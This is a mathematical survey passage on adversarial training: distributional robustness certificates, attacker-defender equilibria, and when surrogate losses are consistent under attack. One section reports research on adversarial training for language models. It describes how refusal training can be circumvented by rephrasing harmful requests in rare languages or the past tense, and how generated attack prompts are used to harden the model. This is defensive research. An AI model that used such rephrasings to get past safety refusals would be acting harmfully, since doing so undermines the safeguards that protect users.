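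The peak is unique and shifts smoothly with the weights, so the conditions of the Danskin argument hold. The gradient at the attacked input is therefore the gradient of the penalised risk, which ordinary adversarial training does not guarantee. Sinha and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, up to an error that depends on how accurately the program finds the peaks. For a network, this means training converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best set of weights.

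These guarantees require smoothness, so they apply only to a surrogate loss and not to the count of mistakes. They also exclude networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and so have kinks. Finding the worst inputs for these networks is NP-hard, and Sinha and colleagues recommend exponential linear units, a smooth alternative. The guarantees also require a high penalty, which means that the attacker must be weak. Sinha and colleagues concede that at lower penalties the method is a heuristic like the others.

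### A certificate from one attack

An ordinary attack search gives a lower bound on the worst expected loss, since a better attack may exist. The penalised attack gives an upper bound. For any penalty weight $\lambda$ and any budget $\rho$, the worst expected loss is at most $\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\lambda]$. This bound is linear in $\rho$ with slope $\lambda$, and it equals the worst expected loss when $\rho$ is the amount of movement the penalised attack used.

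The bound covers the hard cap too. If the cost is the squared distance, an attacker who moves no example further than $\varepsilon$ has an expected cost of at most $\varepsilon^2$, so

$$R_\varepsilon(f)\le\lambda\varepsilon^2+\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\lambda]$$

In practice we only have a sample of $n$ examples, so Theorem 3 of Sinha and colleagues adds an error term of order $1/\sqrt n$, multiplied by a measure of how rich the family of networks is. The bound then holds with high probability for the underlying distribution, for all weights, penalties and budgets at once. They admit that this term may be too large for security-critical uses. They suggest computing the bound on a test set instead, which avoids the term but covers only those test examples.

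Their experiments with MNIST digits used a convolutional network with exponential linear units and 15 ascent steps per attack. They capped the rival methods' training attacks at the root mean square distance that their own attack moved the images in training. All methods reached at least 99% accuracy on untouched test images. Under gradient attacks limited in Euclidean distance or in the largest pixel change, the penalised method made fewer mistakes than the others at small budgets but fell behind at large ones. The penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so even on this easy data set the guarantee didn't cover all of them. The plots of the certificate leave out the statistical error term.

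A small artificial data set shows the effect of smoothness more clearly. The points lie in the plane, one class inside a ring-shaped gap and the other outside, and about 70% belong to the inner class. A robust boundary should sit far out in the gap, to protect the larger class, and equally far out in all directions. The penalised method pushed the boundary outwards with both exponential linear units and ReLUs, but the boundary was nearly symmetric with exponential linear units and lopsided with ReLUs.

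Training against a distribution of attacks has since spread to other forms of adversarial training. TRADES, for example, penalises the difference between a network's outputs on the original and attacked inputs, so a distributional version has to retain the original while the attacker changes the input. *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) does this by storing each example as a triple $(x,x,y)$. The attacker incurs a penalty for moving the first copy and an infinite penalty for changing the second copy or the label. This yields distributional versions of standard adversarial training, of TRADES and of MART, which gives more weight to examples whose true label the network assigns a low probability. The usual versions are the special cases in which a hard cap limits how far each input can move.

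Unlike Sinha and colleagues, Bui and colleagues set an average budget and minimise over the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ as well as the weights. The derivative of the dual objective with respect to $\lambda$ is the budget minus the average transport cost of the current attack, so gradient descent raises $\lambda$ when the attacks exceed the budget and lowers it when they fall below it. Bui and colleagues report that their versions of adversarial training are more robust than the standard ones, and attribute this to an attacker who moves the whole distribution instead of single examples. The dual formula suggests a more modest explanation, because for any given $\lambda$ the program still attacks each example separately, and only the shared $\lambda$ connects the attacks.

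### Why a small charge removes the pure equilibrium

Pinot and colleagues limit the attacker with both a hard cap and a penalty. The attacker can't move an example further than $\varepsilon$, and the penalty is $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, times either the share of examples moved or the average distance moved. Both players are deterministic, and each class can occur anywhere in the input space. This game has no pure equilibrium (Theorem 1), but the game with only a hard cap has one when there are two classes and the classifier is unrestricted.

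For the two normal classes, with the threshold at 0 and a budget of 0.5, we saw an attack that moves only the examples near 0 and fails if the attacker has to commit to it. An attacker who is penalized for movement has to choose an attack of this kind, because moving any other example adds to the penalty without causing another mistake. If the penalty depends on distance, the moved examples stop exactly on the boundary, where the tie rule counts them as mistakes. Whether or not it depends on distance, the defender would do better to swap the labels it assigns next to the boundary.

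The proof is the same for any classifier that uses both labels. The attack removes all examples of the predicted class from a strip next to the boundary. Examples of the other class remain there, because they were already misclassified and the attacker had no reason to move them. So no such classifier is a best response to the best attack against it.

When the attacker faces only a hard cap on movement, shifting both classes by 0.5 works as well as moving only the nearby examples. The attacker can therefore choose the double shift, which supports the equilibrium. Any positive penalty on movement makes it better to move only the nearby examples, and that attack does not support the equilibrium.

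Pinot and colleagues regard the hard-cap equilibrium as pathological because it requires an attacker willing to make useless changes, such as altering every image that a car's camera might receive. This objection is fair if the attacker always moves second, but an attacker who must commit first needs to move the distant examples too.

The two results are consistent, and they barely differ when the penalty is small. Suppose the penalty is $\lambda$ times the share of examples moved. Against the threshold, the attacker's best response moves 15% of the examples, for a payoff of $0.309-0.15\lambda$. The double shift moves all of them, for a payoff of $0.309-\lambda$. If the players choose the threshold and the double shift, the defender can't gain by deviating and the attacker can gain only $0.85\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the old equilibrium is therefore still an equilibrium to within 0.0085,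 and the duality gap is at most 0.0085.

Theorem 1 also needs an exception for classifiers that give the same answer everywhere, which the paper's family includes. These have no boundary, so there is no strip next to it. Suppose both classes have the same normal distribution but minus is nine times as common. Always answering "minus" is then optimal without an attack, and no attack can make this classifier do worse. Doing nothing is the attacker's best response, and neither player gains by deviating, so this is a pure equilibrium.

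Pinot and colleagues draw two further conclusions that go beyond their proof. The first is that the duality gap is always positive, so that an attack designed in advance for all classifiers never does as well as one tailored to a known classifier. But a game can lack an equilibrium and still have a zero gap if one player can approach the best outcome but never reach it. The second is that no deterministic defence can be optimal against every attack. The theorem rules out a classifier that is a best response to its own worst attack, but there may still be a deterministic classifier whose worst case is lower than that of any other.

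### When a mixture helps against a charge

Theorem 2 of Pinot and colleagues is the basis for their claim that some mixture beats any given deterministic classifier. For a charge on the share of examples moved, the mixture uses the original classifier with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise a second one that changes its answer in the strip next to the boundary. The theorem requires

$$\max(\lambda,1-\lambda)<\alpha<1$$

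In the example with two normal classes, let the penalty be 0.1. If the defender always uses the threshold at 0, the attacker's payoff is 0.294. It falls to 0.283 if the defender uses that threshold with probability 0.91 and a threshold at 0.5 with probability 0.09. The second threshold protects some of the minus examples near 0. It also creates new targets, because the attacker can move plus examples from just above 0.5 to where that threshold misclassifies them. But such an attack succeeds with probability only 0.09, which is less than the penalty, so the attacker has no reason to make it.

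Under a hard cap, those attacks on plus examples carry no penalty, and the same mixture raises the error slightly, from 0.309 to 0.310. This agrees with the earlier result that an unrestricted defender with two classes gains nothing by randomising. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the range of permitted $\alpha$ in Theorem 2 shrinks to nothing, and the advantage of randomising disappears. How much randomising helps therefore depends on the penalty the attacker actually faces.

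Pinot and colleagues left open whether their game has an equilibrium when both players may randomise. A theorem that Kim and Kwon cite largely settles this if the defender may assign any probabilities to the labels at each location and the attacker may split examples. It guarantees both players an optimal choice if the cost meets four conditions:

- it is symmetric;
- staying put is free;
- it never jumps up in the limit;
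- a finite cost limits how far an example can move.

Both of Pinot and colleagues' charges, combined with their hard cap, satisfy these conditions in finite dimensions.

### Smooth costs and convergence from samples

Kim and Kwon drop the hard cap altogether and study costs that grow smoothly, such as $(d/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p$ greater than 1. As $p$ increases, this cost tends to zero for moves shorter than $\varepsilon$ and to infinity for longer ones, so it approximates the hard cap. With two classes, the value of the game is

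$$\max_\pi\int\big(1-c_2(x,x')\big)\,d\pi(x,x')$$

where $\pi$ pairs off some or all of the minus examples with plus examples, and $c_2(x,x')$ is the lowest total cost of bringing a pair together. Kim and Kwon identify this as optimal partial transport, which may leave part of the mass unpaired. The pairing formula for the hard cap thus survives with a price attached. Pairs that would cost more than 1 to bring together aren't worth attacking.

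For a single minus and a single plus, equally likely and a distance $s$ apart, the best meeting point is halfway. With $\varepsilon=1$ the value is $\tfrac12\max\big(0,\,1-2(s/2)^p\big)$:

| Distance between the two examples | Hard cap | Cost with $p=10$ | Cost with $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
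| 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the smooth costs, the value falls to zero without a jump. This makes statistics possible, whereas under a hard cap a tiny change in the data can make the value jump, as in the example with three classes. The smooth-cost results rely on the fact that the penalised loss of any classifier, even one with a very irregular boundary, changes at a bounded rate as the example moves. This holds because a successful attack gains at most 1, so the attacker never moves an example so far that the cost exceeds 1, and within that distance the cost has a bounded slope.

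Kim and Kwon use this to prove that equilibria computed from samples approach an equilibrium of the true game. As the sample distribution converges weakly to the true one, some subsequence of the optimal classifiers converges at every input, the corresponding attacks converge weakly, and the limits are optimal for the true distribution. If each class has a density and a connected support, the optimal attack is unique. With two classes, the robust classifier is also unique unless the optimal attack pairs off every example.

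They also prove two central limit theorems about how the value computed from $n$ examples varies from sample to sample. In the first, if the dual problem has a unique solution, the value's deviation from its expectation, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, becomes normally distributed as $n$ grows. The variance is that of the penalised loss across examples, as if the defender had fixed the best classifier in advance and only averaged its losses. Since this loss lies between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most about $0.5/\sqrt n$, or 0.005 for 10,000 examples.

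But the expected sample value isn't the true value. The defender can fit the sample, so the sample value is too low on average, and this theorem doesn't give the size of the gap. The second theorem centres on a population value, but for inputs with random noise added. Both theorems assume uniqueness, which Kim and Kwon establish only for two classes.

The bias may matter more than the fluctuations when inputs have many dimensions. Let $\Delta_n$ be the excess risk, meaning how much worse the sample's optimal classifier does on the true distribution than the best classifier. Kim and Kwon bound it by a constant times the 1-Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution. If the data have a finite third moment, then in $d$ dimensions

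$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_n]\;\le\;\text{constant}\times\begin{cases}n^{-1/2} & d=1\\ n^{-1/2}\sqrt{\log(1+n)} & d=2\\ n^{-1/d} & d\ge3\end{cases}$$

Halving this bound in ten dimensions takes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as many examples. For MNIST, with 784 pixels per image, the factor is $2^{784}$, and the bound is useless unless the images occupy a set of much lower dimension. Kim and Kwon prove a version for bounded data whose exponent depends on the dimension of that set instead. These are upper bounds, so learning may be faster than they imply.

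The $1/\sqrt n$ error in Sinha and colleagues' certificate applies to a fixed family of networks, so although it looks far better than Kim and Kwon's, the two are not directly comparable. Kim and Kwon let the defender choose any measurable classifier, including one that fits chance patterns in the sample.

### A sample that misses ordinary rephrasings

Language models also show the gap between sample and population. A model trained to refuse harmful requests, even when an attacker perturbs them, may still comply with the same request in a rarely used language or in the past tense. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that such failures come from the training data. Adversarial training looks for the worst perturbation near each recorded prompt, but an ordinary rephrasing may be far from all the recorded prompts. In the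 terms used here, the reachable set around the sample leaves out much of the true distribution, however thorough the search within it.

To remedy this, they replace the fixed set of prompts with a generator. They take harmful replies from an existing data set and use a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write prompts that would lead to each reply. For each harmful behaviour they generate 1,000 prompts and keep the 16 that work best against the model they are training, which gives 1,600 in all. They then perturb the numerical representation of each prompt and train the model to refuse. They set no limit on the size of the perturbation, so only the number of search steps restrains the attack. They report considerably higher robustness than earlier methods on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion.

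Hu and colleagues also bound the difference between the robust risk on the true distribution and on the generator's distribution. If the robust loss is at most $M$ in absolute value, and the true and generated prompts for a given reply differ by at most $\eta$ on average in total variation, the two risks differ by at most $2M\eta$. Like Kim and Kwon's result, this bounds the gap by a distance between the training distribution and the true one. But $\eta$ is unknown for natural language, and the bound applies to prompts drawn directly from the generator, whereas the training set contains only the most effective 1.6% of them. For both reasons, the experimental results support the method more than the theorem does.

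## Training with a surrogate loss: when the equilibrium classifier is the wrong one

In most of the games so far, the payoff is based on mistakes, but training minimises a surrogate loss instead. With two classes, "plus" ($y=+1$) and "minus" ($y=-1$), the classifier gives each input a score $f(x)$ and predicts "plus" if $f(x)>0$ and "minus" otherwise. The loss on an example is $\phi(yf(x))$, where $\phi$ is a non-increasing function that tends to 0. The hinge loss has $\phi(\alpha)=\max(0,1-\alpha)$, and cross-entropy with two classes is the logistic loss, $\phi(\alpha)=\ln(1+e^{-\alpha})$. Let $R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f)$ be the robust risk under such a loss, and $R_\varepsilon(f)$ the robust error as before.

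A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every sequence of score functions whose surrogate risk approaches its lowest possible value, the error does too. Without an attacker, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at 0, a classic result that Frank cites. Adversarial consistency is the same requirement for the robust risk and the robust error, and no convex loss meets it for every distribution.

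### Scores that shrink towards zero

Suppose the two classes are equally common and both are uniformly distributed over the same ball, whose diameter equals the budget. The input is then independent of the label, so no classifier has a robust error below 1/2, and a constant classifier achieves 1/2.

If the loss $\phi$ is convex, a score of $\alpha$ at any location gives an average loss of $\tfrac12\phi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\phi(-\alpha)$, which is at least $\phi(0)$. A score of 0 everywhere is therefore optimal. Now let $f_n$ equal $1/n$ at the centre of the ball and $-1/n$ everywhere else. The attacker can move every minus to the centre and every plus off it, so every example is misclassified, with a loss of $\phi(-1/n)$. As $n$ grows, the surrogate risk falls to its minimum, $\phi(0)$, while the robust error stays at 1. With the hinge loss and $n=100$, the surrogate risk is 1.01 and the optimum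 is 1.

*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* adapts this example from earlier work. The ball could be twice as wide, because each data point only has to reach the centre and one other point.

Exact minimisers of the surrogate risk also minimise robust error in this example. Under the hinge loss, the robust risk is at least 1 plus half the difference between the highest and lowest scores in the ball, so a minimiser must be constant there, which gives the optimal robust error of 1/2. But training only approaches the minimum, and classifiers whose surrogate risk is close to the minimum can still have a higher robust error. *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) claimed that, for data with densities, every loss that is consistent without an attacker stays consistent with one, and tried to prove this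 by comparing exact minimisers. The ball example refutes the claim because its data have a density.

### The surrogate game has an equilibrium too

Suppose the attacker commits to a reachable distribution $Q$, and let $\eta_Q(x)$ be the probability that an attacked example at $x$ is a plus. The defender's best response minimises the average loss separately at each location. With $\eta=\eta_Q(x)$, the lowest average is

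$$C_\phi(\eta)=\inf_\alpha\big[\eta\,\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)\big]$$

The minimax theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed states that the order of play makes no difference:

$$\inf_f R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[C_\phi(\eta_Q(x))\big]$$

It holds for two classes in finite-dimensional space and for any $\phi$ that is nonnegative, non-increasing and lower semi-continuous and tends to 0. The loss doesn't have to be convex and the classifier doesn't have to randomise, but the defender must be free to use any measurable score function. Both players have an optimal choice if we allow infinite scores, which are sometimes necessary. For example, at a location with only plus examples, the exponential loss $e^{-\alpha}$ keeps falling as the score rises, so no finite score attains its infimum.

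Let $V_\phi$ be the value of this game, $Q^*$ an optimal attack, and $f$ any score function whose robust risk is within $\delta$ of the value. Then

$$V_\phi+\delta\;\ge\;R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q^*}\big[\phi(yf(x))\big]\;\ge\;V_\phi$$

The second inequality holds because $Q^*$ is reachable, and the third because no score function gets below $V_\phi$ on $Q^*$. The two middle quantities therefore lie within $\delta$ of each other and of the value, which gives two conditions:

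1. on the attacked data, $f$ is within $\delta$ of the best response;
2. against $f$, the attack $Q^*$ is within $\delta$ of the worst.

With $\delta=0$, these are the complementary slackness conditions. The score minimises the average loss at almost every attacked location, and the attack sends almost every example to an input where its loss is the highest within reach. As in the game that counts mistakes, a pair that meets both conditions exactly is an equilibrium.

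Since $Q^*$ doesn't depend on $f$, the same attack is nearly the worst one against every nearly optimal score function. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this may explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another network trained on the same task. The explanation is plausible, but trained networks may be far from optimal, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

According to Frank, a single attack $Q^*$ is optimal for all these losses at once. There is also a function $\hat\eta$, equal to $\eta_{Q^*}$ on the attacked data, such that choosing the best score for $\hat\eta(x)$ at each $x$ gives an optimal score function for every loss. In the game that counts mistakes, it is optimal to answer "plus" where $\hat\eta>\tfrac12$, and also optimal to answer "plus" where $\hat\eta\ge\tfrac12$. So if a loss is consistent without an attacker, the equilibrium score built from $\hat\eta$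 has the right sign wherever $\hat\eta$ differs from 1/2.

### Why ties in the attacked data matter

The two conditions are also sufficient when we count mistakes instead of using the surrogate loss. If a sequence of classifiers meets both in the limit, its robust error approaches the optimum. We can therefore ask whether meeting the conditions for the surrogate implies meeting them for the mistake count.

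The first carries over whenever the surrogate is consistent without an attacker, because it concerns an ordinary learning problem on the attacked data. The second can fail, because the error count jumps at a score of 0 while the surrogate changes smoothly. In the ball, leaving the data in place is an optimal attack. Against $f_n$, no attack can raise the average hinge loss by more than $1/n$, but moving the examples to and from the centre raises the error from 1/2 to 1.

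This requires scores near zero, which a nearly optimal defender has little reason to use unless the attacked classes are equally likely. A score of 0 can be optimal only when $\eta=\tfrac12$, because for any other $\eta$ a consistent loss has $C_\phi(\eta)<\phi(0)$, so the expected loss at 0 exceeds the minimum by a fixed amount.

The failure disappears if a score of 0 is too costly even there. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks* proves that, for continuous losses, this is the exact dividing line. A loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if

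$$C_\phi(\tfrac12)=\inf_\alpha\tfrac12\big[\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big]<\phi(0)$$

| Loss | Formula | Loss at score 0 | Lowest average at even odds | Consistent under attack for every distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hinge | $\max(0,1-\alpha)$ | 1 | 1 | no |
| logistic | $\ln(1+e^{-\alpha})$ | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{\alpha})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| shifted sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{\alpha-1})$ | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |
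| ρ-margin | $\min(1,\max(0,1-\alpha/\rho))$ | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

The ordinary sigmoid is not convex, but it still fails because $\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)$ is 1 for every score. Shifting it to the right makes this sum larger at a score of zero than at scores far from zero. When the two classes are equally likely, the shifted sigmoid's expected loss is therefore lowest as the score goes to plus or minus infinity, and the ρ-margin loss is lowest at scores of at least ρ in absolute value. In the ball example, a constant score of −ρ has a ρ-margin risk of 1/2, while $f_n$ has a risk of 1, so $f_n$ no longer approaches the minimum.

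These losses are harder to train with. The ρ-margin loss is flat at 1 for all negative scores, so an example with a clearly wrong score contributes nothing to the gradient. The theorem also assumes an unrestricted classifier. Frank and Niles-Weed cite a result that no surrogate of this form is adversarially consistent for one natural class of linear functions.

### Data on which convex losses still work

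The other way to avoid the failure is to have data without ties. Whether the data qualify depends on how many optimal robust classifiers there are.

Two optimal regions $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equivalent up to degeneracy if every region that contains $A_1\cap A_2$ and lies inside $A_1\cup A_2$ is also optimal. The defender can then classify each point that lies in only one of the two regions either way without raising the robust error. The optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy if every two optimal regions are equivalent in this sense.

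Frank assumes that the data have a density, that the loss is consistent without an attacker, and that $C_\phi(\tfrac12)=\phi(0)$, as with the usual convex losses. The loss is then adversarially consistent on the given distribution if and only if the optimal robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The classifier is unique in this sense exactly when some optimal attack leaves the classes equally likely only on a set of probability zero.

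To prove that uniqueness is necessary, Frank generalises the ball example. If the classifier isn't unique, some region between $\{\hat\eta>\tfrac12\}$ and $\{\hat\eta\ge\tfrac12\}$ is not optimal. Frank keeps the best scores wherever $\hat\eta\neq\tfrac12$, and where $\hat\eta=\tfrac12$ uses $1/n$ inside this region and $-1/n$ outside it. As $n$ grows, the surrogate risk approaches its minimum, but the robust error stays fixed above its own minimum.

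For two equally common normal classes with variance 1 and means −1 and 1, uniqueness holds exactly when the budget is below 1. At a budget of 1, the attacker can make the classes identical, so a score of 0 everywhere is optimal for a convex loss. If the score is instead $1/n$ at the even integers and $-1/n$ elsewhere, the attacker can move every minus point to an even integer and every plus point off the even integers, so the robust error is 1, as in the ball. This failure matters little in practice, because at such budgets the best classifier ignores the input. If the two normal classes have the same mean and different variances, uniqueness holds at every budget, and a consistent convex loss always works.

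Minimizing the hinge risk can also fail to minimize the robust error when the budget is small. In the earlier example, the inputs are evenly spread, mostly minus to the left of 0 and mostly plus to the right, and every threshold from −0.2 to 0.2 is optimal at a budget of 0.2. An optimal attack puts 30% of the data between −0.2 and 0.2 and makes the classes equally common there. Suppose the defender's score is −1 to the left of this interval and 1 to the right, and inside it is $1/n$ at 0 and $-1/n$ everywhere else. As $n$ grows, the hinge risk falls to its minimum of 0.80, but the robust error stays at 0.475, above the optimum of 0.40.

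Before the attack, the odds in this example are three to one at every input, and the best ordinary classifier is unique. Clear labels in the original data therefore don't guarantee a unique robust classifier. Nobody has a general rule for when a well-behaved distribution keeps the robust classifier unique under a small attack budget, and Frank lists this as an open problem. If some classifier has zero robust error, as when the classes lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, every loss that is consistent without an attacker is also consistent with one, even if the data has no density.

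### How closely the error follows the surrogate

Consistency concerns a limit, but a defender stops training at some point short of it. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) bounds the excess robust error, the amount by which it exceeds the optimum, in terms of the excess surrogate risk. Suppose that under some optimal attack for the surrogate, $\eta_{Q^*}$ is almost surely at least $a$ away from 1/2, and that $C_\phi(\tfrac12-a)<\phi(0)$. Then

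$$R_\varepsilon(f)-\inf R_\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f)-\inf R_{\phi,\varepsilon}}{\phi(0)-C_\phi(\frac12-a)}$$

The proof concerns examples that the classifier gets right at their attacked location but wrong somewhere else within the attacker's reach. If the score at the attacked location is far from zero, the surrogate loss must be clearly higher at the other location, so the attack is far from the worst one. If the score is close to zero, it is far from the best response to the attack. Both gaps add to the excess surrogate risk, and balancing them gives the constant of about 2.6.

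For example, if we separate the two halves of the data with odds of three to one by a gap at least twice as wide as the budget, leaving the data unchanged is an optimal attack, so $a=\tfrac14$. The excess robust error is then at most 5.2 times the excess hinge risk and at most 20 times the excess logistic risk.

For losses that are consistent on every distribution, we can set $a=0$, and the bound then holds for all data. The factor for the ρ-margin loss is 5.2, but *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks* gets a factor of 1 by a direct argument. The ρ-margin loss is never below the count of mistakes, and the two games have the same value because $C_\phi(\eta)$ equals $\min(\eta,1-\eta)$, the lowest error at a location. If some classifier has zero robust error, the factor is $1/\phi(0)$ for any loss with $\phi(0)>0$.

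For convex losses on data where ties have probability zero but near-ties occur, the bound is more complicated. Let $H(z)$ be the smallest concave function that is never below the share of attacked data with $|\eta_{Q^*}-\tfrac12|\le z$. For an excess surrogate risk of $r$, let $t$ solve $\phi(0)-C_\phi\big(\tfrac{1+t}2\big)=r/6$. When $H(t)$ is small, the excess robust error is at most

$$6\left(t+\sqrt{2e\,H(t)\,\ln\frac1{2H(t)}}\right)$$

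where $e$ is Euler's number. As $r$ shrinks to zero, so does the bound, but very slowly. In the example with normal classes at −1 and 1 and a budget of 0.5, $H(t)$ is at most about $2.8t$. To guarantee a robust error within 0.1 of the optimum, the excess hinge risk would have to be about 0.00001, and the excess logistic risk below $10^{-11}$. No test set could measure a risk that precisely. The factor of 6 is an artefact of the proof, and nobody knows how much better the best possible bound would be.

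### Cross-entropy and the attacker's best distribution

For the logistic loss, the best score at a location is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, and the lowest average loss is

$$C_\phi(\eta)=-\eta\ln\eta-(1-\eta)\ln(1-\eta)$$

This is the entropy of the label at that location, a measure of how uncertain it is. Averaged over the attacked inputs, it gives the conditional entropy of the label given the moved input, $H_Q(Y\mid X')$. The minimax theorem therefore becomes

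$$\inf_f R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}H_Q(Y\mid X')$$

An attacker who must commit first chooses the reachable distribution in which the label is most uncertain given the input. Because attacks don't change the class frequencies, the entropy of the label on its own is fixed, so this is the same as minimising the mutual information between the moved input and the label.

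With the two normal classes at −1 and 1 and a budget below 1, the optimal attack is again to shift both classes towards each other by the full budget. The log-odds on the attacked data, which are the equilibrium scores, are

$$f^*(x)=2(1-\varepsilon)x$$

| Budget | Equilibrium score at $x$ | Robust cross-entropy | Optimal robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2x$ | 0.36 | 0.159 |
| 0.5 | $x$ | 0.58 | 0.309 |
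| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.500 |

As the budget grows toward 1, the scores shrink but keep the correct signs. At a budget of 1, the score is 0 everywhere, so its sign no longer determines a class. Just below 1, the logistic loss is still consistent, but the scores over most of the data are close to 0. A network with small errors in its scores can then have nearly optimal cross-entropy but the wrong sign in many places.

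Pinot and colleagues' objection that the original equilibrium relies on useless moves also does not apply to the cross-entropy game. With a budget of 0.5, moving a minus example from −5 to −4.5 raises the cross-entropy loss, because the score rises by the same amount. Every example has a single worst input, half a unit closer to the other class, so shifting both classes is the attacker's only best response.

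## A linear classifier trained by alternating best responses: an equilibrium that training misses

A proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't show that training will reach it. The simplest way to look for one is to have the players take turns choosing a best response to each other's latest choice, but in the three-point game this process never converges.

Suppose the defender starts with the left classifier. The attacker moves the minus at 0 to −1 and the plus at −1 to 0, and leaves the plus at 1 in place because the left classifier already misclassifies it. The left classifier now misclassifies every point. On the same attacked data, the right classifier misclassifies only the plus at 0, an error of 1/4, so the defender switches to it. The attacker responds with the mirror image of the first attack, which raises the error back to 1, and the defender returns to the left classifier.

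In every round, the defender picks a classifier that does well against the latest attack but has a robust error of 1 against the next. Choosing between the same two classifiers by a fair coin toss would give a robust error of 3/4, the value of the game. No single round comes close to this equilibrium strategy, but the average over many rounds equals it because the cycle uses each classifier half the time.

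### Features that the attacker can reverse

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, found a similar failure in a game with a pure equilibrium, where the defender doesn't need a coin at all. Each example has a label $y=\pm1$ and several numerical features. Feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ in the plus class and $-\mu_i$ in the minus class, and the features are independent of each other given the label. The defender chooses a weight vector $w$ and answers with the sign of $w^\top x$. The attacker may change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. If $\delta(x,y)$ is the change to an example, the payoff is the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights:

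$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\,1-y\,w^\top(x+\delta(x,y))\big)\big]+\frac\lambda2\|w\|_2^2$$

A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, which lets the attacker bring its two class means together or push them past each other. The attacker's best response to a fixed $w$ is to shift feature $i$ by $-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which is the same for all examples of a class.

Two noiseless features are enough to produce a cycle. We put every plus example at (1, 0.4) and every minus example at (−1, −0.4), with a budget of 0.8 and $\lambda=0.01$. The first feature is robust and the second is not. By symmetry, we only need to follow the plus examples.

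If both weights are positive, the attacker lowers both features, moving the plus examples to (0.2, −0.4). The classifier's best response to these data has weights (1, −2). The attacker then lowers the first feature and raises the second, moving the plus examples to (0.2, 1.2), and the classifier's best response has weights of about (0.14, 0.81). Both weights are positive again, so the cycle repeats.

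| Weights | Score of an unmoved plus | Score after the best attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 0.2 | −2.2 | 1 |
| (0.14, 0.81) | 0.46 | −0.30 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Both classifiers in the cycle classify all the original data correctly and misclassify all the attacked data, while a classifier that ignores the second feature classifies both sets correctly. Choosing between the two classifiers in the cycle by a fair coin toss would lower the robust error only to 1/2.

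The weights (5, 0) belong to the equilibrium, but alternating best responses would move away from them even if training started there. Balcan and colleagues assume that during training the attacker doesn't perturb a feature whose weight is zero. The plus examples therefore move to (0.2, 0.4), the defender responds with (1, 2), and the cycle begins.

### Why the weights may never settle

In general, if a non-robust feature has a positive weight in one round, its weight in the next is zero or negative, and the reverse holds for a negative weight (Theorem 1 of Balcan and colleagues). The attack lowers the feature's mean in the plus class from $\mu_i$ to $\mu_i-\varepsilon$, which is at most zero, so the defender no longer has a reason to give the feature a positive weight.

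Changes of sign don't rule out convergence, because the weights could shrink towards zero as they alternate. To exclude this, Balcan and colleagues consider data with one robust feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise, and $d$ weak features with positive means $\mu_j$ below $\varepsilon/2$. Let $\mu'$ be the vector of the weak features' means and $\sigma$ an upper bound, at least 1, on the features' standard deviations. If

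$$p<1-\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma}{\|\mu'\|_2}+\frac{\lambda}{2\|\mu'\|_2^2}+\sqrt{\frac2\lambda}\,\sigma\right)$$

then in every round the weak features account for at least this share of the squared weights:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^2+\sum_j(\mu_j+\varepsilon)^2}$$

The weight vector can't shrink to zero, so each change of sign moves the weights by at least a fixed amount, and they don't converge.

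The condition requires many weak features and a large $\lambda$. With $p=0.7$, $\sigma=1$, weak means of 0.01 and $\lambda=10$, a million weak features are enough, but the guaranteed share is then only about 0.1% for a budget just above 0.02. The theorem therefore proves that the weights keep moving, but not that they move enough to matter. The condition isn't necessary for a cycle, since the two-feature example cycles without meeting it.

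### What the equilibrium classifier ignores

To construct an equilibrium, Balcan and colleagues let the attacker shift each robust feature by the full $\varepsilon$ towards the other class, and each non-robust feature just enough to make its mean zero in both classes. A feature that has mean zero in both classes and is independent of the others only adds noise to the score. Noise can't lower the average of a convex loss, and a non-zero weight adds to the penalty, so the defender's best response is to give such a feature zero weight.

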